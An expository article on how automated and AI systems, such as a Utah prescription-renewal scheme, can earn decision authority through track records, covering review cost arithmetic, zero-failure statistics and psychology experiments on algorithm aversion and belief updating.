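# Earning delegated authority through track record in high-stakes automated decisions

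## Authority, deference and what a track record can show

In the study of automation, delegated authority means the set of decisions that a system may carry out without a person approving them first. Autopilots and driverless taxis have a good deal of it, and AI agents that write software increasingly do too. Engineers have long asked how much authority a given system should have. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) goes back to 1951, when a US National Research Council committee listed what people do better and what machines do better in preparation for a national air traffic control system.

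One natural approach is to make a system earn its authority. It starts under close supervision, and people record how its decisions turn out and loosen or tighten the supervision accordingly. Hospitals treat junior doctors in roughly this way. With software, much of the difficulty is in deciding how many good decisions are enough and telling whether a decision was good.

### From advice to action

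An AI system can be given different levels of authority over repeat prescriptions, such as those for a blood-pressure drug. At the lowest level, it reviews the patient's history and recommends whether to continue the same pills at the same dose, and a doctor decides. At the next level, it prepares the renewal and sends it to the pharmacy once a doctor has approved it. At the third, it sends the renewal immediately and a doctor reads the file later, perhaps the same week. At the highest, it handles every renewal itself and doctors check a sample, say one file in twenty. Utah is trying a scheme of this kind. According to the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems, doctors there check renewals before they reach the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000.

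The biggest change comes in the middle step, when the doctor stops approving each renewal beforehand and reviews it later. A mistake she catches before approval takes a few minutes to correct. With later review, the patient may have swallowed the wrong tablets for several days before anyone notices, so she prevents less harm even if she catches just as many mistakes. Sampling also makes evidence arrive slowly. If one file in twenty is checked, it takes 60,000 renewals to produce 3,000 checked ones.

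Engineers use finer scales. The ten-level scale that Cummings reproduces runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human, and it includes a level where the person has a limited time to veto an action before the machine carries it out. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define levels by the user's remaining role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates capability from justified authority, and adds that it should be possible to reduce authority as well as increase it. So a high test score doesn't by itself give a system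 more authority, because someone has to grant that authority and should be able to withdraw it.

A person defers to a system when she acts on its judgement in place of her own, and overrides it when she rejects its recommendation or action. Either can be a mistake, and *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of the psychology, gives cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Both groups lacked appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. This matters in practice because a doctor with forty files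 to clear before lunch may approve them all without trusting the system.

A track record is the counted outcomes of a system's past decisions, together with the number of decisions and the conditions under which the system made them. One example is three harmful errors in 3,000 renewals of blood-pressure drugs for adults, made from March to June with the same software throughout. "99% accurate" is incomplete because it leaves out the number of decisions and the conditions.

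### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the system's error rate, L the loss from an uncaught error, and q the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Each review costs r. Reviewers also sometimes reject correct decisions, and h is the expected harm per case from these wrong overrides.

Without review, the expected loss per case is pL. With review it is r + h + p(1 − q)L, that is, the cost of looking, the harm from bad overrides and the loss from errors that the reviewer misses. Subtract one from the other, and review is worth its cost as long as

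p · q · L > r + h

Suppose bad renewals cost $10,000 each on average, a doctor catches 60% of them, each review takes $5 of her time, and wrong overrides do $1 of harm per case. The right-hand side is then $6 and the left-hand side is p times $6,000, so they are equal at p = 0.001. Reviewing every renewal therefore saves more than it costs only if the system makes more than one error in a thousand. If the doctor reviews renewals only after patients have the pills, q falls to the share of the loss that she can still prevent.

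The rule is decades old. In its simplest version, one checks whenever the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of checking divided by the loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and cites work by Murphy from 1977. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version for invoices and bank statements that allows for errors that remain after review.

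People tend to forget the risks that human intervention introduces. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that came out of a seminar on human oversight, includes them among the risks that good oversight should reduce. They can be large enough to make human review do more harm than good. In the environmental case study of *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), the theory predicted that sending cases to a reviewer would raise overall accuracy only if the reviewer was right more than about 93% of the time. The measured threshold was between 90% and 95%, and a less accurate reviewer made the results worse than the machine's alone.

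Values of q vary widely. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians missed two thirds of these on average, which puts q at about one third. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a catch rate of nearly 90%.

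Putting these into the example, with q at one third, raises the break-even error rate from 0.1% to 0.18%, so a worse reviewer means the system is allowed to work unchecked sooner. The arithmetic is right, but it only compares checking with not checking, and assumes the system will be used either way. The $5 spent on a reviewer who catches nothing is wasted. But if the system errs in 5% of cases, removing that reviewer still leaves an expected loss of $500 per renewal, and it makes more sense to find a better reviewer or stop using the system.

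People who look longer find more errors, so q also depends on how long the reviewer spends checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to unwind if missed, checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. In this model, trusting the system too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A worker who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 6.7 times the average time needed to find an error on every task, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable can lose 1.4 times. Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer checking AI-written financial briefs. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the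 reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through.

### How many clean cases

All this assumes that people know p. In practice they have to infer it from the record, and the best possible record is a run of cases with no failures.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of one correct decision is 1 − p, and the chance of n independent correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Look for the error rate at which a clean run of that length would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

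(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent cases with no failure. For thirty operations without a disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate is about one in ten. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons keep the rule in mind whenever a report lists zero complications.

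To support the threshold of 0.1% in the prescription example, then, takes about 3,000 failure-free renewals. (The exact equation gives 2,995.) A single failure along the way pushes the requirement to roughly 4,700. Combining the two formulas gives the number of clean cases directly, n ≈ 3qL/(r + h), and it grows in proportion to the stakes. With q, r and h as before:

| Loss per error | Error rate at which review stops paying | Failure-free cases needed |
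|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |

A clinic that renews a hundred prescriptions a day would complete the number of cases in the second row in a month and the number in the last row in a little over eight years. A doctor's quick check costs $5 however serious the decision, which is why review is so hard to remove where mistakes are expensive.

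The 95% confidence level is a cautious choice. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can backfire when people use them as estimates in a decision calculation. A statistician who starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely would put the expected rate at 0.1% after only 998 clean cases. Requiring 3,000 gives some protection against the possibility that a clean record was due to luck.

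### What the count takes for granted

Three thousand renewals, ten for each of 300 patients, may provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent cases. A system that misreads a patient's kidney function will probably misread it all ten times. If each patient's ten renewals are either all correct or all wrong, the record contains 300 independent trials and supports a bound of 1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the same warning about invoices that share one supplier's template.

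The system and its work also have to stay the same. If the vendor replaces the model in month four, the new one has no record of its own, though most people would give it some credit for its predecessor's. An error-free record with blood-pressure tablets for healthy fifty-year-olds is weak evidence of how the system will handle blood thinners in a nursing home. In the model in *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), old results lose weight at a steady rate, and a record that nobody updates drifts back towards whatever people assumed at the start.

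A track record includes only the failures that someone detects. The Utah Medical Board (2026), objecting to the state's scheme, wrote that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal therapy "for months or years". A three-month record would count all of these patients as successes. The same problem arises if the reviewing doctor is the only person checking for errors and she catches 60% of them. In that case, 3,000 reviews without a catch put an upper bound only on the rate of errors she would notice. Showing that the full error rate is below 0.1% would take about 5,000 such reviews, assuming the 60% figure is right.

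Review can also make a system look more accurate than it is, which Azevedo calls masking. In his worked example, a system is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is correct. A manager who looks only at the finished work assumes the system is 90% accurate and removes the reviewer, and accuracy falls to 67%. Azevedo concludes that a system's authority should be based on its output before anyone corrects it, which means keeping the drafts.

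The assumption about severity is the most likely to do damage, because averages hide differences in severity. Suppose a renewal system makes a trivial slip in one case in 100, costing $10 to correct, and a grave error in one case in 10,000, costing $1 million. The slips cost an average of ten cents per case, and the grave errors cost $100. Yet a record of 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of containing no grave errors. Such a record would show about 30 slips, and a $5 review of each case would seem far too expensive, even though a reviewer who caught 60% of the grave errors would prevent an average of $60 in losses per case.

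*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that, however an average score is weighted, one system can score higher than another and still be worse on what matters. With ten equally weighted fields, a system that reads nine perfectly but always gets the sign of the payment wrong scores 90%, and beats a system that is right 80% of the time on every field. The paper proposes setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error and refusing automatic processing if the upper bound for any of them exceeds its limit, whatever the overall score. Each limit then needs its own supply of clean cases.

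### Agreement and correctness

The figure people most often have is an agreement rate, the share of a system's decisions that a human reviewer endorses. Doctronic, the company behind the Utah scheme, says that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). This figure measures agreement with physicians, so it does not show that the system's error rate is 1%.

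But the physicians make mistakes too. If each renewal is a yes-or-no decision, physicians are wrong in 3% of cases and the system disagrees with them in 1%, then the system's error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 4%. It is 2% if the system is right in every disagreement, and 4% if it is wrong in every disagreement and also repeats all the physicians' mistakes. The agreement rate alone is not enough to determine where in that range the error rate falls, but even 2% is far above 0.1%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that the company has graded its disagreements with clinicians by medical risk. This is useful, but it leaves out cases where the system and the clinicians made the same mistake.

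Reviewers can also agree with a system because its answer influenced them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The agreement rate from those sessions would still have looked excellent. Because the suggestions were simulated and 30% of the last forty were wrong, the drop may be a different size in a working clinic. Still, a reviewer who has seen the system's answer first is a poor judge of whether it was correct. A second doctor who has not seen the answer is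 a better check, and the patient's later health, where it can be observed, is better still.

### The person who would otherwise decide

None of this requires the system to be perfect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether the renewal scheme should require access to a patient's full electronic record, weighs the advantages of that access against the information American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. This is the right kind of comparison, but it answers a different question from the inequality. Suppose doctors working alone make a harmful mistake in one renewal in 200. A system that errs in one case in 500 is better than the doctors, but on the earlier figures it is still worth checking. A system that errs in one case in 100 makes twice as many mistakes as the doctors, but if a reviewer catches 60%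 of them, only one case in 250 still contains an error. The system and reviewer together are then better than the doctors alone, provided wrong overrides do little harm.

A fair comparison measures both options the same way. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that mixing methods, such as using a pessimistic bound for one option and an ordinary estimate for the other, can produce incoherent rankings. Lijo proposes a blind audit of finished work done with and without the tool, then weighing the time saved against the time needed to deal with extra errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth having only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. For prescriptions, that means auditing the doctors' own renewals as strictly as the machine's, preferably before the machine is introduced.

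## Experiments on choosing between a person and an algorithm

Even after a fair comparison with doctors, a renewal system with a good record gains authority only if the people in charge are willing to use it. Psychologists have tested this willingness in the laboratory by showing people how well a forecasting algorithm performs and then letting them choose whether to rely on it.

### Seeing a better model make mistakes

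The best-known experiments are in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They saw eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and had to predict how well the applicant went on to do, as a percentile of the class. They could also use a statistical model based on the same facts, which the experimenters said "thoughtful analysts" had built.

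People were randomly assigned to four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another made 15 forecasts themselves, with the same feedback. A third saw the model's forecasts alongside their own, and a fourth skipped this stage. Before forecasting for ten more applicants, everyone had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. They earned $1 for each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

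The model outperformed the participants. In the group that saw both sets of forecasts, the model missed by 23.1 percentiles on average and the participants missed by 26.7. Over the ten paid forecasts, the model would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts. *An example data analysis*, which reworks the original data, reports how many people chose the model. *Reproducing the original findings* does the same for a later online experiment, in which 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. They saw ten practice forecasts, then chose between the model's forecast and their own for a single paid one. The model's errors were about half the size of theirs.

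| What participants had seen | Chose the model, MBA task | Chose the model, airline task |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model perform made participants 40 percentage points less likely to use it in the MBA task and 14 points less likely in the airline task. Their choice barely changed when they saw their own mistakes.

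A short record can mislead, and some participants had reason to doubt the model. In the MBA task, about a third of those who saw both sets of forecasts did not see the model do better. In the airline task, only one in ten did not, and use of the model still fell. Dietvorst and colleagues also compared people who had seen the model do better with people who had never seen it perform. In three of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, those who had seen it do better were clearly less likely to choose it. In the fourth, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

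Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In the MBA task, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen nothing and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among people who had seen nothing and 2.47 among those who had tried the task, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake. The experiments did not match mistakes one for one, but the model's errors were smaller on average, which makes the result more striking.

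Of the participants who had seen both sets of MBA forecasts, 77% bet on themselves, even though the group, on average, correctly judged the model to be more accurate. They estimated that the model's forecasts would be within five percentiles of the correct value 37% of the time and their own 32% of the time. The true rates were about 18% and 14%.

This is awkward for any scheme in which a system earns authority. Publishing an accurate record is supposed to help a good system, but here the model lost many of its users after they saw a record that was accurate and favourable. Hiding the errors would have kept more of them, but it would do the same for a bad model. A hospital could instead decide, before the first results come in, what error rate would justify less checking. Doctors could then judge the record against that rate, not only against their memory of the last mistake.

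### A small right to change the forecast

The same researchers then looked for ways to keep people using an imperfect model in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In the first experiment, 288 people predicted high-school students' scores on a maths test, knowing that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

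The next experiment, with 816 people, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could make no changes, 47% chose the model. When they could move a forecast by up to ten, five or two percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. People with the two-percentile limit moved forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average, so their final forecasts stayed very close to the model's. In both experiments, groups that could make small changes were more accurate than groups that could make none, because fewer people relied on their own forecasts instead of the model's.

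In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned their average error and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% of every group kept using the model in some form after learning their error, though an average error may be easier to forgive than a series of individual mistakes. In the second round, people who could adjust the model by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). Those who could adjust it freely were off by 20.3, and those who forecast without it by 24.5. Because people chose their own methods, some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

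The kind of control people have over a model's forecasts matters more for accuracy than for their willingness to use the model. In an airline task from an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, people could change ten of the model's twenty forecasts by any amount. This raised the share choosing the model from 47% to 77%, but the group was no more accurate than people who couldn't change any forecasts, partly because some of the changes were large.

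Limiting doctors to a small, mostly symbolic override makes sense only if they know nothing important that the model doesn't. The same draft cites work by Fildes and colleagues on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting error and their small ones did no good. A limit of two percentiles would have allowed only the adjustments that didn't help.

Being allowed to adjust forecasts also made people more willing to use another person's. When participants could choose forecasts from someone with the same stated average error as the model, letting them make small changes raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. This effect does not depend on the forecasts being good, so the option to adjust could presumably also lead people to rely on a bad model when they should not.

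### Why small errors weigh so much

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer an explanation based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. People care most about the first unit of error and less about each further one. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12 (Chicago Booth, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*).

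Suppose, for illustration, that people's displeasure at an error equals the square root of its size. An algorithm that always misses by 9 then causes a displeasure of 3. A person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 the other half has a larger average error, 10, but causes an average displeasure of only about 2.2. Anyone who reacts this way will prefer the person despite the larger average error.

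In these studies, people would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings. They also became more likely to choose their own forecasts as the task became less predictable, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. Some chose their own even though they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes the researchers' conclusion that waiting for technology to improve won't solve this. Even the best possible algorithm will keep making errors in an unpredictable field.

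Whether it is a mistake to prefer the option that seems more likely to be near-perfect depends on how much worse large errors are than small ones. The MBA task paid only for forecasts within five percentiles, so a forecast that missed by 40 earned no less than one that missed by 6. Wanting near-perfect forecasts therefore made sense, although the model also produced more of them. With drug doses, one large error usually does far more harm than several small ones, so the same preference could lead a hospital to choose the more dangerous option.

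Diminishing sensitivity also leaves part of the 2015 result unexplained. In the airline task, every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Among people who expected the model to make perfect forecasts more often than they would themselves, only 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

Inflated expectations may account for some of this. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get about 17 right themselves. The real figures were 6 for the model and 2 for people. Chicago Booth also reports Dietvorst's view that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some performance target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. Doctors who hoped for no errors could therefore reject a renewal system that makes fewer errors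 than they do.

Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. If they were right, forgiving a person more readily would be reasonable, since a fixed formula repeats its mistakes. But people showed little sign of learning in the MBA task. Their average error was 26.7 percentiles in the practice round and 26.6 in the paid round, although the two averages cover somewhat different groups.

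### Advice from an algorithm with no visible record

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163 and settles on 152, the weight given to the advice is 9/20, or 45%. A weight of 0% means ignoring the advice, and 100% means adopting it completely.

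In experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants received the same numerical advice, and only its stated source varied. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged other people's estimates. When 202 people guessed how heavy a person in a photograph was, they gave the advice 45% weight if they were told it came from an algorithm and 30% if they were told it came from other people. The figures were 37% and 21% for predictions of song rankings, and 38% and 26% for predictions of romantic attraction. The researchers also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the romance experiment. On average, they expected participants to give less weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from other people.

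People also preferred the algorithm when they chose directly between it and a person. In one experiment, 39 of 52 people asked for advice from an algorithm instead of another participant. Logg and colleagues then used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 work, but told people nothing about past performance. People chose the algorithm 88% of the time over another participant's forecast, but only 66% of the time over their own. So some apparent distrust of algorithms is attachment to one's own judgement. That can't explain all of it, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people turned away from a model they had seen err even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

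The two sets of results are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in both sets of experiments were willing to use an algorithm before they saw it err. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and neither had the people in the first two rows of the table above, most of whom also chose the model. People often lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, but not always. Logg and colleagues cite 1999 work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make errors.

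Left to themselves, people in these experiments trusted the model most when they had no evidence and less after seeing evidence in its favour. This is roughly the reverse of earned authority, which is supposed to grow with the evidence. However, participants saw only ten or fifteen forecasts before making a single choice. Experiments with many rounds of feedback are a better test of whether reliance eventually settles at a sensible level.

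People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people's guesses, so participants would have done best to adopt it outright. They gave it a weight of 34%. They gave advice from a single person a weight of 24%, when about 50% would have been best.

Experts were more resistant. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals on the photograph task and three forecasts, including one about when Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. The public gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. When given algorithmic advice, the professionals forecast less accurately than the public. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because it rests on three questions and the advice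 on one of them was badly wrong. The professionals' discounting of advice is more worrying, because professionals would supervise a system in high-stakes work. But an expert who knows nothing about an adviser's record has some reason to be cautious.

### The average over many experiments

Later researchers have pooled these studies, usually reporting Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle et al., 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, a mild preference for humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to AI would be more favourable than a random response to a human about 44% of the time. The preference for humans had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

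An average this close to zero can hide large differences between tasks. Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). They expected people to prefer AI only if it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. To test this, coders rated each task on both points, as MIT Sloan also describes. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives these results after the removal of eight outliers:

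| AI seen as more capable | Personal treatment seen as necessary | Average d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.54 to −0.32 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.47 to −0.25 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −0.64 to −0.31 |

Only the first row, which includes sales forecasts, shows a preference for AI. In contrast, patients often prefer a human doctor to diagnose skin cancer even when the AI is more accurate. Results also vary a good deal within each row. In the first, 80% of new results are expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so another study of the same kind could easily find a slight aversion to AI.

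If Qin and colleagues are right, a track record may persuade people that a system is capable without persuading them to choose it. A patient who wants a doctor to treat her as an individual may not care that the system made three errors in 3,000 cases.

The finer details are less certain. Qin and colleagues found that people liked AI more when it had a physical body, as a restaurant robot does, but Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to embodied AI. At least one of these patterns probably depends on which experiments the researchers included.

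*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The interventions had an average effect of 0.23 on a measure much like Cohen's d. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. One suggestion for future research is to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful. This might increase use, but an algorithm's popularity is a poor substitute for a count of its errors. For high-stakes decisions, an intervention should also make people less willing to follow a system that performs badly.

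### Imagined decisions and real work

Many preference studies use vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that people imagine themselves in. In a study by Promberger and Baron, cited by Logg and colleagues, people imagined being patients and followed a recommendation to have an operation more often if it came from a doctor than from a computer. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) call such a preference a "softer" form of algorithm aversion when people have no clear evidence about which adviser performs better. Without that evidence, it is hard to say they chose wrongly.

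What people say about AI may also differ from what they do. Qin and colleagues found more favourable responses in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic experiments. Neither finding shows how much authority a hospital would give a system after six months of use.

Vignette experiments are weaker evidence about how people supervise automated systems than records of how doctors and judges override real recommendations. A person answering a vignette usually makes one choice and never learns whether it was right. A doctor supervising a renewal system has to accept or reject one recommendation after another, often in a hurry, and may have to answer for the result. She may also know things about the patient that the system doesn't.

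The paid forecasting experiments are more demanding than vignettes, but participants could win or lose at most ten dollars, and no one came to harm. The experimenters also knew from the start that the model was better, so they could call rejecting it a mistake. A hospital trying out a new system doesn't yet know whether it is better. A doctor who stops relying on it after several bad renewals may be overreacting to a good system, or she may have correctly spotted a bad one.

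## Experiments on learning how reliable an AI is through repeated use

A doctor who supervises a renewal system sees its results every week and has many chances to correct a mistaken first impression. In the experiments closest to her situation, people repeatedly decide whether to follow an AI. If they see the correct answers, their reliance slowly moves closer to the AI's accuracy but doesn't fully match it. Without the answers, their reliance can be unrelated to its accuracy.

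### How much one more error should matter

To say that people learn too slowly, one needs a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule for revising a probability. Suppose a user has no idea how accurate an AI is and treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s correct answers out of n, she should put the chance that the next answer is correct at

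(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the plain success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Here is what it gives for two records that are both 90% correct:

| Record | Estimate | After one more error | After one more correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 86.4% | 82.6% | 87.0% |
| 180 of 200 | 89.6% | 89.2% | 89.7% |

One more error lowers the estimated accuracy by 3.8 percentage points after 20 answers and by 0.4 points after 200, because each new result gets a weight of 1/(n + 3), where n is the number of earlier answers. The estimate is also much less certain with the shorter record. After 18 correct answers out of 20, there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is between about 70% and 97%, compared with roughly 85% to 93% after 180 out of 200.

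So a doctor who barely changes her mind about a system's error rate after one mistake in a long record may be reasoning well. She would be wrong to do the same in the first week. (A mistake that reveals a new and dangerous kind of failure is another matter, since this formula only counts errors.)

### Stated and observed accuracy

Developers usually give users an accuracy figure before they start using a model. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether such a figure still matters once people have seen the model at work. For each of forty speed dates, the 1,994 participants predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or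 95% of the time on earlier data. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 16 out of 20.

The model's stated accuracy affected how often people switched to its answer, but the effect shrank after they saw the model's score. In a second experiment, stated accuracy still had an effect after the model scored 100% in the first half, but had at most a very small effect after it scored 55%. In a third experiment, observed accuracy changed people's trust regardless of the accuracy they had been told.

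This behaviour is sensible, because a model that is right 95% of the time makes four or more errors in twenty cases only about 1.6% of the time. Someone who is told to expect 95% accuracy but sees 80% therefore has good reason to suspect that the new cases differ from the old ones. A hospital that gets worse results than the vendor promised should suspect the same.

### Ten rounds with the answers shown

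*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave participants feedback after every decision, rather than once as Yin and colleagues did. The 240 American adults in the study did ten rounds of each task: grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. The researchers scripted the AI assistant to be right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

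The more firmly a Bayesian holds her starting belief, the less she should change it in response to new evidence. To measure this firmness, the researchers asked people before each task how reliable they would think the AI was after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Someone whose estimate would drop from 70% to 60% after a single error is behaving as if she had already seen about six answers, while a drop to only 69% would imply 69 answers.

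On average, people's stated beliefs moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule required. With looser rules about which participants' answers to include, the figure was 0.47 to 0.49. At the 0.52 rate, a user who had seen 18 correct answers in 20 would lower her estimate by about two percentage points after another error, when she should lower it by nearly four.

Beliefs also predicted delegation. With self-confidence held constant, a ten-point higher belief in the AI went with about 20% higher odds of delegating. Ten points more self-confidence went with about 14% lower odds. People delegated least in grammar, where the AI was worst, but that doesn't prove they had learned its accuracy. Grammar tasks always used the 30% script, so people may have delegated less there because they felt more able to check a sentence than to plan a trip.

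An AI's record in one task appears to affect how reliable people expect AI to be in the next, but the correlational evidence for this is weak. People who ended one task rating the AI's reliability ten points higher began the next with a rating about three points higher, but much of this could come from some people being more optimistic about AI in general. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the link almost disappeared. The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test. Coming from a task in which the AI was right 90% rather than 30% of the time raised the next starting rating by about five points.

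Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants were using what looked like the same assistant, and good work on one task is some evidence of competence on another. The carryover was also modest, at five points.

### People whose answers never change

An average of one half could mean that everyone learns at half speed, or that half the people learn properly and the rest don't learn at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed data from the same 240 people to distinguish between these explanations. Participants' stated beliefs did not change after 67.3% of rounds. When they did change, they moved an average of 0.95 times as far as Bayes' rule required.

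The second figure probably makes people look better than they are, because it includes only the times they moved the slider. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten reports large changes of mind but not small ones. For the same reason, an unmoved slider doesn't prove that her belief stayed the same.

The researchers also compared 18 models of how each person's answers changed over a task. For 42 people (17.5%), the best description in all three tasks was that they never updated, while for 125 people (52%) it was not the best description in any. These labels are rough because each rests on only ten answers. The method recognised only 60% of simulated people who never updated.

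People who never moved the slider in thirty rounds finished an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, exactly where they had started. Everyone else improved from an average of 30.5 points away to 21.1 after ten rounds, but a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have finished about 4 points away.

Knowledge of AI, self-confidence and skill at the task did not predict which reviewers would be classed as never updating. To identify doctors who won't learn, a hospital would have to watch how they responded to results.

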